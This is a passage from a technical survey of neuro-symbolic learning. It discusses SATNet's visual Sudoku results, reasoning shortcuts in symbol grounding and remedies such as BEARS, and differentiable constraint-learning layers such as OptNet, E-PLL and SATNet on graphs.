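The argument is weaker for SATNet itself. The layer keeps its inputs fixed, and the board score covers all 81 cells, so a misread clue should stay wrong. Topan and colleagues cite their test with one altered clue, described earlier, as evidence that SATNet can cope with wrong clues. However, the 3.2% of boards that SATNet solved in that test all still had a legal solution. It solved none of the boards where a conflict, such as two 3s in the same row, could have revealed the error. Topan and colleagues still call the ceiling a good guideline.

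The assumed accuracy of 99.2% is a bigger weakness. It is a published figure for LeNet, but Chang and colleagues point out that the SATNet experiment used a network about ten times larger. The ceiling rises quickly with the classifier's accuracy, from 69.5% at 99.0% accuracy to about 83% at 99.5%.

Using measured accuracies instead predicts SATNet's scores well. In the grounded runs by Topan and colleagues, the classifier read 99.0% of clues correctly, so about 69.5% of boards should have every clue right. SATNet solved 96.6% of boards when given correct clues. Multiplying 69.5% by 96.6% predicts a score of 67.1%, and the actual score was 66.5%. For the repaired system without the proofreader, the same calculation predicts 64.7%, and the actual score was 62.8%. SATNet's visual scores are therefore about what we would expect if it corrected no misread clues.

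### Why 98.8% of cells means only 66.5% of boards

A system that gets 98.8% of cells right makes about one error per board on average. If the errors were independent, only 0.988^81, or about 38%, of boards would be completely correct. The actual figure was 66.5%, so the errors must cluster on fewer boards, with an average of about 2.9 wrong cells on each failed board.

Misread clues explain much of this pattern. Each misread clue counts as one wrong cell, and it can also cause the layer to fill in blank cells in the same row, column or box incorrectly. When 1% of clues are misread, a board has on average about 0.36 wrong clues and 0.61 wrong cells among those the layer filled in.

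In the repaired system, the proofreader raised board accuracy from 62.8% to 64.8% but lowered cell accuracy from 98.6% to 98.4%, so the two scores can move in opposite directions. Slightly fewer boards failed, but the failed boards contained more errors on average.

### When the clusters don't match the puzzle

The clustering step doesn't use the puzzles, so it works only if the groups it finds in the images match the symbols in the puzzles. MNIST is a favorable case because digit shape stands out clearly enough to form nine usable groups, even though InfoGAN also picks up stroke thickness and slant.

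*On Symbol Grounding in Machine Learning* (Topan, 2022) describes a harder version of Sudoku with pictures of animals instead of digits. The nine symbols might depend on the animals' species, their color, or the way they face, and only the solved puzzles can show which. If the clustering step sorted the pictures by color when the puzzle was about species, the later steps would have little chance of success, because the Symbol Grounding Loss can rename groups but can't form new ones.

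The user also has to know the number of symbols in advance. Topan and colleagues suggest allowing several clusters to share one digit, which could make the clusters more accurate. For example, a 7 with a crossbar and a plain 7 could start in different clusters.

Topan argues that symbol grounding can be called "solved" only for a particular problem, not in general. For visual Sudoku with MNIST digits, calling it solved is fair if that means the system no longer needs clue labels. Sudoku also makes grounding easier because its many labeled blank cells will eventually contradict any wrong naming of the groups. With weaker labels, a wrong naming can satisfy all the rules and fit all the training data, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

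## Wrong symbol meanings that still satisfy the rules

The smallest example of a reasoning shortcut needs only two images. Each shows a 0 or a 1, and the only label is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ. The system has the correct rule from the start. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every answer right:

| Digits in the images | Label | Digits the network reads | Answer from the rule |
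| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A network that gives the digits wrong meanings that still satisfy the rules has the same training loss as one that reads them correctly, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't help. The digits in visual Sudoku have a similar ambiguity.

### Where the mistake does damage

If the system only computes the XOR of two images, swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change its answers. With three images, where the XOR is 1 for an odd number of 1s, every answer is wrong, because flipping all three digits turns an odd number of 1s into an even number and vice versa. If the user keeps the network but replaces XOR with addition, the system outputs 2 for two images of 0 and 0 for two images of 1.

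In their introduction to reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still always stops when it should. But if an ambulance used the same network with a rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, it would drive on with pedestrians in the road. The mistake also undermines formal verification, because a proof that the car always stops for whatever the network labels "pedestrian" guarantees little about whether the car stops for real pedestrians.

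Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured the problem on MNIST-Half, a digit addition task with only four sums in its training data:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

A network can fit all four by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. When trained on this task, DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all got at least 90% of the sums right but read only about 43% of the digits correctly. On other combinations of the same digits, they got almost no sums right.

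### Counting the shortcuts

A deterministic shortcut always makes the same substitutions. To count these, let g be the digits that the images really show, α(g) the digits that the network reads, and β the rule that turns digits into an answer. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of functions α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The formula subtracts 1 for the function that reads everything correctly.

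In the XOR task, g has four possible values, two with the answer 0 and two with the answer 1. If the network looks at both images together, it can read each pair as either of the two pairs with the same answer. That gives 2⁴ = 16 functions, one of which is correct and 15 of which are shortcuts. If it reads each image separately with the same classifier, it has to make the same substitutions in both images. The only shortcut is then to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

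The table applies the formula to some variations of the task.

| Training data | Shortcuts, images read together | Shortcuts, images read separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XOR labels for all four pairs | 15 | 1 |
| XOR labels for matching pairs only | 63 | 3 |
| XOR labels for all pairs, plus digit labels for the pair 0, 0 | 7 | 0 |
| XOR and "and" labels for all pairs | 3 | 0 |

Reading images separately helps in every row. The other changes work by covering more or fewer combinations, labelling some symbols, or adding a second task with a more informative rule.

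When M combinations share an answer, they multiply the number of functions by Mᴹ. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so they contribute a factor of 10¹⁰. For ordinary digit addition with all 100 pairs, a network that reads both images together has about 5 × 10⁷⁸ shortcuts.

When the label is the sum of two digits, a network that reads each image separately cannot fit all the labels with wrong digit meanings, because a pair of identical digits labelled 2d can only show the digit d. Kaifu Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a general version of this argument in 2023. Marconato and colleagues explain its condition as requiring that repeating one symbol throughout the input give a different answer for each symbol. If this holds and the network reads each image separately, reducing the error on the answers to zero also reduces the error on the symbols to zero. XOR fails the condition because 0, 0 and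 1, 1 have the same answer. Addition meets the condition, but the training data for MNIST-Half, which uses addition, leaves out 2 + 2, 3 + 3 and 4 + 4.

Adding a task helps only if it distinguishes between the readings that remain. Suppose the training data has two pairs of digits, (4, 5) and (3, 2). Labelling each pair with both its sum and its product, as the introduction recommends, still allows a wrong reading, because swapping 4 with 5 changes neither label. The introduction is therefore not quite right that only the correct reading fits these labels. A third label, for whether the first digit is greater, would rule out the swap.

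A network can also be uncertain, for example by giving two wrong readings a probability of one half each. For DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Semantic Probabilistic Layers, every such shortcut is a mixture of deterministic ones. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, a perfect fit to the answers therefore guarantees correct symbols. This doesn't hold for some versions of fuzzy logic.

### Checking the rules before training

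In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat assigning meanings to a network's outputs as a constraint problem. Each unknown is the meaning of one output, and the constraints come from the task. If the problem has exactly one solution, the task has no shortcuts.

One test for shortcuts is to swap two meanings and check whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts and the meanings are one-to-one, every such swap breaks a constraint. But a task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. In their counterexample, each of three outputs must be one more than the one before, counting modulo 3. The intended meanings are 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two breaks a constraint, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both satisfy all of them.

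Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving that a Boolean formula has no solution. But an answer set solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

The researchers also wrote a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one output that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats until no shortcuts remain. The last column gives the number of outputs the procedure had to fix when several outputs could share a meaning.

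| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Outputs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (colored shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
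| SDD-OIA (simulated driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

On the digit tasks, knowing one or two meanings is enough to exclude the shortcuts. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix the meaning of every output, so the rules did not reduce the labelling needed. This result may be too pessimistic, because the researchers built the constraints for the four harder tasks from only two to eight artificial examples each, and more examples would exclude more shortcuts.

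In the two failed cases, the researchers report that the procedure didn't finish within 100 steps. This is odd because each step fixes an output that was still free, so the procedure as described should finish within 21. They attribute the failures to the difficulty of finding a minimal repair, but the procedure doesn't look for one. An implementation problem seems more likely.

They also show that ruling out k shortcuts with r symbols takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, each giving the meaning of one output. For example, suppose four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, the first and last add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight one-to-one readings fit, of which one is correct and seven are shortcuts. Since log₄ 8 = 1.5, one label can't be enough, but two are.

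### Scoring symbols separately from answers

In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a suite of tasks prone to shortcuts, including the eight above. To assess what a network has learned, a tester needs the correct symbols as well as the correct answers. The usual measures are symbol accuracy (called concept accuracy in papers), F1, and a table of which symbols the network confuses.

The suite also measures collapse, the share of symbols that the network never uses. The MNIST-Half shortcut described earlier uses 0, 1, 2 and 3 but never 4, so its collapse is 0.2. The XOR swap has a collapse of zero even though every digit is wrong, so a low collapse doesn't show that the symbols are correct.

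The suite's countrss tool estimates the number of shortcuts before training. It encodes the conditions on α as a logical formula and runs an approximate model counter on it. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes that the network processes each object separately.

A tester who lacks the correct symbols can train several networks to high accuracy on the answers and compare how they read the inputs. If the readings differ, at least one network has learned a shortcut, but matching readings don't rule one out, because all the networks may have learned the same one.

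### What each remedy can rule out

The most direct remedy is concept supervision: labelling some of the symbols and adding a loss for misclassifying them. If the network classifies each image separately, labels for a few digits also help with new combinations. If it processes whole scenes, it may need labels for every combination of symbols, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

Prototypes are an alternative that needs only a few labelled examples of each symbol. The system averages the network's internal representations of each symbol's examples, then classifies new inputs by their distance from these averages. In theory, this removes as many shortcuts as full supervision, provided each symbol forms a separate cluster. According to the introduction's summary of results, both methods prevented all shortcuts on digit addition and Kandinsky, but neither did on BDD-OIA.

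Some remedies need no extra labels:

- **Reconstruction** trains a second network to redraw the image from the symbols. This rules out reading both 2 and 4 as 3, because a single symbol can't be redrawn as two different digits. It doesn't rule out the XOR swap, since the second network can learn to draw a 0 from the symbol 1. It is also hard to apply to street scenes, where a pedestrian has to be separated from the background.
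- **Entropy terms** reward the network for using all the symbols about equally over a batch of images. They discourage collapse too, but nobody has proved that they reduce the number of shortcuts.
- **Smoothing** softens symbol grounding by preventing the network from becoming fully certain of any reading. This excludes deterministic shortcuts, but an even mixture of two readings with the same answer still fits the labels perfectly.

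These remedies can conflict. Smoothing spreads probability over several symbols, while reconstruction and concept supervision need definite ones.

### Why independent probabilities cause overconfidence

If the labels fit the correct reading and the swapped one equally well, the network should give both the same probability. Given a 0 and a 1, it should assign one half each to the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0). The answer would still be certain, because both readings have an XOR of 1.

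Many probabilistic systems can't represent this. To make counting easier, they assume the symbols are independent given the images, so the probability of a pair is the product of its two symbols' probabilities. If each image is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, all four pairs have a probability of 0.25, and the answer 1 has a probability of only 0.5.

In the earlier example, the probability of the answer 1 is a + b − 2ab, where a and b are the probabilities that the first and second images show a 1. This probability reaches 1 only when one of a and b is 0 and the other is 1. Training therefore pushes the network to be certain of one reading, even when nothing in the data favors it over the other.

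### BEARS: an ensemble of conflicting readings

The BEARS method avoids this limit by averaging several networks, each of which can still model the symbols as independent. If one network assigns probability 1 to (0, 1) and another assigns probability 1 to (1, 0), their average gives each reading a probability of one half, while the answer still has probability 1.

BEARS trains the members one at a time. Each new one maximizes

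log p(answer) + γ₁ × KL(new member, average so far) + γ₂ × entropy of the new member

where γ₁ and γ₂ are weights that the user chooses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The average includes the new member. If the first member is certain of (0, 1), a second that agrees has a KL term of 0, while one that is certain of (1, 0) has a term of ln 2, or about 0.69. Both fit the answer equally well, so training favors the one that disagrees. Where the labels do determine a symbol, disagreeing would make the answer less likely, so the members still tend to agree.

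Marconato and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The table shows their results for DeepProbLog.

| What the error measures | DeepProbLog alone | With BEARS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-Half symbols, familiar sums | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| MNIST-Half symbols, new sums | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| MNIST-Half answers, familiar sums | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| MNIST-Half answers, new sums | 0.92 | 0.39 |
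| BDD-OIA symbols, all together | 0.84 | 0.58 |

In the first and third rows, DeepProbLog's confidence in its answers was almost perfectly calibrated while its confidence in the symbols was badly wrong, which makes shortcuts hard to notice. BEARS greatly improved calibration on the symbols but did slightly worse on the familiar answers. An ordinary ensemble, with no reward based on the symbols, reduced the first figure only to 0.64. An error of 0.58 on driving images is still large, and training time grows with the number of ensemble members, usually 5 to 10.

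BEARS lowers a model's confidence in wrong symbol meanings but doesn't correct them. Its main practical use may be in choosing which objects to label. On Kandinsky, the researchers started with labels for ten red squares and then labelled the objects whose symbols were most uncertain. When they used BEARS to measure uncertainty, symbol accuracy passed 90% after 50 more labels. Choosing objects at random, or by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, left accuracy at around 75%.

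A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one network. It starts with every symbol hidden and fills them in over several steps, so later symbols can depend on earlier ones. For the XOR pair, it could choose the first digit at random and then make the second different. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or beats BEARS on calibration.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

A network can also satisfy an "if–then" rule by keeping the "if" part false. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this by removing every label for the digit 6 and instead supplying the rule "if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, then it is a 6."

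A network trained with semantic loss never read an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it satisfied the rule every time without recognizing a single 6. DeepProbLog and NeurASP didn't recognize any 6s either. The researchers' own method recognized 92.3% of them, and the existing system DeepStochLog recognized 97.7%. When 9 was the missing digit, the researchers' method scored 65.6% and DeepStochLog scored 96.2%.

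The new method stores the rules in a matrix, with a row for each rule and separate columns for each statement and its negation. The truth value of an "and" of n statements is max(0, s − (n − 1)), where s is the sum of their truth values. An extra statement, z, becomes true when a constraint is broken, and training pushes z toward false.

For MNIST-Half, the paper prints a rule that makes z true if the label is 5 and the network has not classified the images as 2 and then 3. If the network assigns 0.7 to that classification, the three statements in the rule have the values 1, 0.3 and 1, so z is 2.3 − 2 = 0.3 and the loss is −ln 0.7. The loss would be the same if a person had labelled the pair "2, 3", so the rule supplies the information that the task is meant to withhold.

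The researchers then added sums to MNIST-Half. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly. One version of NeurASP used ordinary arithmetic, and the other used a list of digit pairs for each sum.

| Training sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | NeurASP, arithmetic | NeurASP, listed pairs | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original four | 0.2 | 19.1 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
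| Plus 0 + 2 | 0.2 | 19.1 | 41.1 | 97.4 | 68.3 |
| Plus 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 0.2 | 27.1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

Takemura and Inoue conclude that their method and NeurASP resist shortcuts better because each network output corresponds to a definite statement. The table supports this only weakly. The original four sums determine only the digits 0 and 1, which make up about 41% of the test images, so a shortcut would produce the 41% scores. These scores also suggest that the experiments used looser rules than the printed rule, which would have left no ambiguity.

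DeepProbLog's 0.2% must come from an ordinary training failure rather than a shortcut, because any reading that fits the four sums gets every 0 and 1 right. In the BEARS study, the same system read about 43% of digits correctly on this task. Once the training data includes 0 + 2, only the correct reading fits, so the remaining errors in the lower rows are training failures too. The jump from 41.1% to 97.4% between the two versions of NeurASP suggests that how the rules are written accounts for much of the difference.

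### When the system also learns the rules

A system that learns its rules can get the symbols wrong, the rules wrong, or both. Marconato and colleagues call any such combination that still gives the right answers a "joint reasoning shortcut". In the XOR task, 16 readings fit the labels when the rule is fixed and the network reads both images together. If the system can also learn any rule that maps pairs of digits to answers, 168 combinations of reading and rule fit.

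Some wrong meanings only rename the symbols and adjust the rule to match. These are harmless because a few labelled examples can restore the right names. Others fail on new data. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, a system could learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answers 0, 0 and 1 on the training pairs, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Labelling the digits wouldn't prevent this, because the system can read both digits correctly and still learn subtraction.

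## Other modules that learn constraints from examples

SATNet stores its rules as weights in a relaxed MAXSAT problem. Other systems store them as linear equations, tables of costs or limits on how many variables are true. The choice affects how a system can learn its rules and how large a problem it can handle.

### Linear equations in a quadratic program

Two years before SATNet, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built a layer that solves a quadratic program:

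minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

The solution z is the layer's output, and training can adjust any of the other quantities. For 4 by 4 Sudoku, z has 64 entries, one for each digit in each cell, and none may be negative. The vector q favors solutions that match the clues, and Q is a small fixed term. Training has to find the equations in A and b. One correct equation, for example, makes the four entries for a cell add to 1.

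At the solution, three conditions hold:

- Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0
- Az = b
- λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for every inequality i

The multipliers ν and λ measure how strongly each constraint limits the objective. If a learned number changes slightly, z, ν and λ must shift so that all three conditions still hold. Differentiating the conditions gives a system of linear equations for these shifts. As in SATNet, solving one related system then gives the gradients for every learned number. OptNet's solver already does most of this computation in the forward pass, so the backward pass adds almost no computation.

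Suppose a cell can hold one of two digits and a clue favors the first. The layer has learned the equation z₁ + z₂ = 0.8, although the right-hand side should be 1. The solution is z₁ = 0.8 and z₂ = 0. Raising the right-hand side raises z₁ by the same amount, so training on the squared error (0.8 − 1)² moves the right-hand side toward 1. But making the clue slightly weaker doesn't change the solution, because z₂ stays at 0 and the equation then fixes z₁ at 0.8. A digit classifier that supplied the clue would therefore learn nothing from this cell. None of the Sudoku experiments with OptNet or the two newer layers described below used images.

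Amos and Kolter trained the layer on 9,000 puzzles. It learned most of the rules within three epochs and did much better on 1,000 new puzzles than a ten-layer convolutional network, which overfitted. But the computation grows with the cube of the number of variables, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables. 9 by 9 Sudoku has 729, close to that limit, which fits the slow progress Wang and colleagues saw.

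The layer is also hard to train from scratch. In a signal-denoising test, OptNet had to learn which differences between neighboring values to penalize. Starting from random weights, it had a test error of 53.3, compared with 29.8 for an ordinary network and 16.5 for a standard hand-written formula. Starting from that formula and adjusting it reduced OptNet's error to 14.4. OptNet was learning the objective in this test, not the constraints, but the results suggest that refining a known structure is much easier than discovering one.

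### Newer layers on Sudoku

*A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) avoids solving the large system of equations in the backward pass. Its layer solves the problem once and records which inequalities are at their limit. It then adds the loss gradient, scaled by a small factor, to the objective and solves again, treating those inequalities as equations. The change between the two solutions, divided by that factor, approximates the gradient.

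On 9 by 9 Sudoku, this layer learns A and b, so it learns rules instead of adjusting given ones. Its training loss fell about as fast as with exact gradients, and the version specialized for quadratic programs took about as long as OptNet's solver. But Zhao and colleagues report only loss, time and memory, not how many boards the layer solved, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned Sudoku.

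*ODYN* (Rojas, Papatheodorou and colleagues, 2026) does report results on new boards, but only for 4 by 4 puzzles. Its layer also learns A and b. After training on 500 puzzles, the layer produced no invalid boards in 1,000 tests in six of eight numerical setups. In the other two, which used single precision with a compressed form of the equations, the solver reached its iteration limit.

This is a good result for so few examples, but the test is easy, because the solutions to 500 randomly drawn puzzles would include about 82% of the 288 completed 4 by 4 boards.

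Rojas and colleagues also state that allowing fractions loses nothing in Sudoku, because the matrix of rules is "totally unimodular". In such a matrix, every square block has a determinant of −1, 0 or 1, which guarantees solutions in whole numbers. The statement is wrong even for 4 by 4 boards. Take the rules for a single digit in row 1, column 3, the bottom-right box, row 3 and column 1. Five cells link these rules in a ring, with each cell in exactly two of them:

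| Cell (row, column) | Rules that contain it |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 3) | row 1, column 3 |
| (4, 3) | column 3, bottom-right box |
| (3, 4) | bottom-right box, row 3 |
| (3, 1) | row 3, column 1 |
| (1, 1) | column 1, row 1 |

The determinant of this block is 2 or −2, depending on the order of the rows. More generally, if linear programming solved Sudoku of every size, it would do so in polynomial time, which would prove that P = NP because Sudoku on boards of arbitrary size is NP-complete. A layer of this type can work well on small boards, but it isn't guaranteed to choose a single digit for each cell on larger ones.

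### Gradients through an unmodified solver

Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, found a way to replace a discrete solver's zero gradient with a useful one, at the cost of one extra call to the solver. It works for any solver that takes a list of costs w and returns the choice y with the lowest total cost w·y:

1. Run the solver on w to get y.
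2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to y.
3. Add this gradient, multiplied by a constant λ, to the costs.
4. Run the solver again to get y′.
5. Use (y′ − y)/λ as the gradient for w.

Suppose a network gives route A a cost of 2 and route B a cost of 3, but B is correct. The solver returns A, so y = (1, 0). If the loss counts wrong entries, its gradient with respect to y is (1, −1). With λ = 1, adding this gradient to the costs changes them to 3 and 2, and the solver returns B. The gradient with respect to the costs is then (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), so training raises the cost of A and lowers the cost of B.

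With λ = 0.1, the new costs would be 2.1 and 2.9, so the solver would choose A again and the gradient would be zero. Zhao and colleagues need a very small change because their solutions vary smoothly, but here the change has to be large enough to alter the solver's choice. Vlastelica and colleagues used values of λ around 10 to 20 and report that the exact value wasn't critical.

They tested the method on the Warcraft maps, with a network that predicted the cost of each tile and Dijkstra's algorithm to find the lowest-cost path. On 30-by-30 maps, 94.0% of the paths had the minimum cost. CASPER, which enforces rules on directly predicted paths, reached 12.1% on maps of this size. In another test, the input was a set of 40 national flags and the label was the shortest tour of the countries' capitals. The system found the exact tour 96.7% of the time. To do this, the network had to learn roughly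 where each capital lies on the globe, although no label gave a location.

These results are impressive, but the system learned only costs. Dijkstra's algorithm and the tour solver already encoded what counts as a path or a tour.

Constraint mining instead starts with a known objective and infers the constraints. *An Integer Linear Programming Framework for Mining Constraints from Data* (Meng and Chang, 2021) does this from pairs of an objective and its best solution. For example, suppose the objective is to maximize 3a + 2b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, and the best allowed solution is a = 0 and b = 1. That solution scores 2, while any solution with a = 1 would score at least 3, so the constraints must forbid a = 1.

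Each example adds an inequality of this kind, and together these inequalities give an outer boundary for the allowed solutions. The solutions in the data are all allowed, so they give an inner boundary. Meng and Chang used the method to learn 9 by 9 Sudoku and minimum spanning trees without being told the rules. It needs no gradient through a solver, but it requires the objective behind each example.

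### Learning pairwise costs without a solver

A system can also learn rules as costs, because a very high cost has the same effect as a constraint. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* describes two ways to do this for Sudoku. The earlier method ran an exact solver throughout training. It solved every test board, but took more than 50 hours to train on 1,000 examples. The newer method trains without the solver and took about three and a half minutes on 100 examples.

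Both learn a table of costs for each pair of cells, and the total cost of a board determines its probability:

P(board) = exp(−total cost) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities of all boards add up to 1. Computing it exactly would mean summing over 9⁸¹ ways to fill the grid. Pseudo-likelihood avoids this by asking an easier question: how probable is the correct digit in one cell, given the correct digits in all the others? The answer involves only nine options:

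P(cell i holds v | the other cells) = exp(−mᵢ(v)) / Σᵤ exp(−mᵢ(u))

Here mᵢ(v) is the total cost of putting v in cell i, given the rest of the board, and the sum runs over all nine digits u. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the correct digits' probabilities.

### Why plain pseudo-likelihood misses rules

On a solved board, a cell's row alone determines its digit, because the other eight digits all appear in that row. A system that has learned the row rule can therefore predict every cell almost perfectly without learning the column or box rules.

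Suppose the correct digit in a cell is 3, and the system is learning the penalty for putting a 7 there when the same column already contains a 7. The gradient for this penalty is proportional to the probability that the system currently gives to the wrong 7. This probability starts at 1/9, or about 0.11, and falls to about 0.006 once the penalty for repeating a digit in a row reaches 5. When the row penalty reaches 10, the probability is less than 0.00005, and the system has practically stopped learning the column rule.

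At inference, most of the row is usually blank, so the missing rules matter. A system trained with plain pseudo-likelihood couldn't solve even simple Sudoku boards.

The solution is a loss called E-PLL, which ignores a random set of the other cells when predicting each cell (10 out of 80 in the Sudoku experiments). If the ignored cells include the 7 in the row, the row no longer rules out a 7. The probability of a 7 then rises to about 0.49 in the example with a cost of 5, and the column rule again receives a strong gradient. Ignoring 10, 20, 50 or 70 cells worked in at least nine of ten runs, while ignoring none or all 80 always failed.

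### Sudoku and Futoshiki results

In all ten training runs, E-PLL learned rules that solved all 1,000 test boards, each with only 17 clues. At inference, an exact solver finds the board that minimizes the learned cost function, so correct rules always give the correct answer. SATNet, trained on 9,000 boards, solved only about 86% of 17-clue boards.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the network receives the row and column of each cell. It applies one learned function to all 3,240 pairs of cells, so a rule learned from one pair can carry over to others. SATNet must learn separate weights for each variable. A system that depends on coordinates would probably need far more data in Wang and colleagues' scrambling test, which left SATNet's score unchanged.

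Symbolic Sudoku doesn't require a neural network. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* lists an older type of rule learner that has none and needed 200 examples and less than a minute. The advantage of E-PLL is that the costs can depend on other inputs. In Futoshiki, for instance, signs between some neighboring cells show which digit must be larger, and the signs differ from puzzle to puzzle. Nine of ten runs solved every test grid after half an hour of training on 1,000 small grids.

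E-PLL also works for puzzles with several solutions, because it never compares the solver's answer with the label. Training used at most five solutions per board, and the system found a valid solution for every test board.

### Visual Sudoku brings the solver back

E-PLL needs a complete board, but ungrounded visual Sudoku provides no labels for the clue cells. The system fills in the missing labels by running an exact solver with its current rules and digit classifier, then trains on the completed board. This takes one solver call per board, so training is no longer solver-free.

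Early in training the rules are nearly random, which makes the solver slow. The researchers therefore began with 17-clue boards, which have the fewest missing labels, and gradually added boards with more clues.

They trained on 9,000 boards from the harder RRN dataset and compared the results with those of the system by Li, Huang and colleagues. The table shows percentages for test boards with 17 to 34 clues.

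| System | Single digits read correctly | Boards right without correcting digits | Boards right after correction | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-PLL | 98.8 | 69.3–72.9 | 92.1–93.4 | 3.2 hours |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | 99.6–99.7 | 90.7–93.1 | 92.2–94.4 | 4.7 hours |

The final scores are about equal, but the systems reach them differently. The E-PLL classifier misreads more digits, and the solver repairs about 20% of the boards by finding digits that conflict with the rules. The other system reads most boards correctly to begin with, so there is little left to repair. (The paper's caption calls this test "grounded", but its text describes training without clue labels.)

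### Protein design

Designing a protein resembles Sudoku in some ways. The designer starts from a three-dimensional shape and chooses one of 20 amino acids for each position so that the chain folds into that shape. Some combinations don't fit at all, and others fit better or worse, so the system has to learn an objective as well as constraints.

The researchers trained a network on 17,000 known proteins, some with more than 1,000 positions. The network predicts a 20 by 20 table of costs for each pair of nearby positions. They measured how often the designed sequence had the same amino acid as the natural protein. The median was 48.4% with E-PLL and 45.1% with plain pseudo-likelihood. The plain version failed completely on Sudoku but did reasonably well here, probably because most of the costs are moderate preferences rather than strict rules.

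On a separate set of small proteins, E-PLL matched 33.0% of the natural amino acids, compared with 17.9% for the energy function in Rosetta, a widely used design program. Proteins with quite different sequences can fold into the same shape, so 100% isn't a realistic target. The test doesn't show whether the designed proteins would fold.

This is the largest problem any system in this section handled, but the system used an approximate solver at inference because exact search was too slow. The paper doesn't report a training time for proteins. Pairwise tables can't directly describe interactions among three or more amino acids.

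### Constraints that count true variables

The counting rules that Li, Huang and colleagues learn are more compact than tables for pairs of variables. A single rule can require that exactly one of nine variables is true, while a table for a pair can only forbid combinations of values for those two variables.

To learn a rule, the system has to determine which variables belong to the rule's group. Each variable gets a weight w, which should end up as 0 or 1. During training, w can take any value in between, and the penalty w(1 − w), which is zero only at 0 and 1, pushes w toward one end. The penalty makes the optimization harder because w can settle at the wrong end. Such problems are called difference-of-convex programs and are NP-hard in general.

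The user also has to choose the maximum number of rules and the number of any extra variables in advance. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* counts these choices as a disadvantage compared with E-PLL, which has few settings. But the counting rules are explicit, while the pairwise costs need a further step to become strict constraints.

### SATNet on graphs

*Graph Reasoning Networks* (Zopf and Alesiani, 2022) uses the SATNet layer to classify graphs, for example by whether they contain a certain pattern of connections. The layer receives one bit for each possible connection between two nodes. It can also receive features from a graph neural network, which builds a description of each node from those of its neighbors.

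SATNet treats each position in the list as a different variable, so the system first puts the nodes in a standard order. Otherwise the same graph could produce many different lists. The list grows with the square of the number of nodes, reaching 190 bits for 20 nodes, so the researchers used only graphs with at most 15 or 20 nodes.

On artificial graphs, SATNet, given the list of connections, detected whether a graph was connected with 98% accuracy, compared with 70% for a graph neural network alone. On five tests involving small patterns such as triangles and squares, it scored 81% to 100%, while the graph neural network scored 51% to 63%.

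However, these results don't show that SATNet's reasoning caused the difference, because the graph neural network didn't receive the list of connections. In two of the tests, every node had exactly three neighbors. A standard graph neural network computes the same values for every node in such graphs, so it can't distinguish one graph from another. An ordinary network given the same list of bits would have been a fairer comparison.

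The methods performed about equally on real data. The test sets had only 26 to 40 graphs, so a single graph could change the score by up to four points. Zopf and Alesiani also found it difficult to train the graph neural network and the SATNet layer together because the two needed different learning rates, as Chang and colleagues had found with digit classifiers.

### The methods side by side

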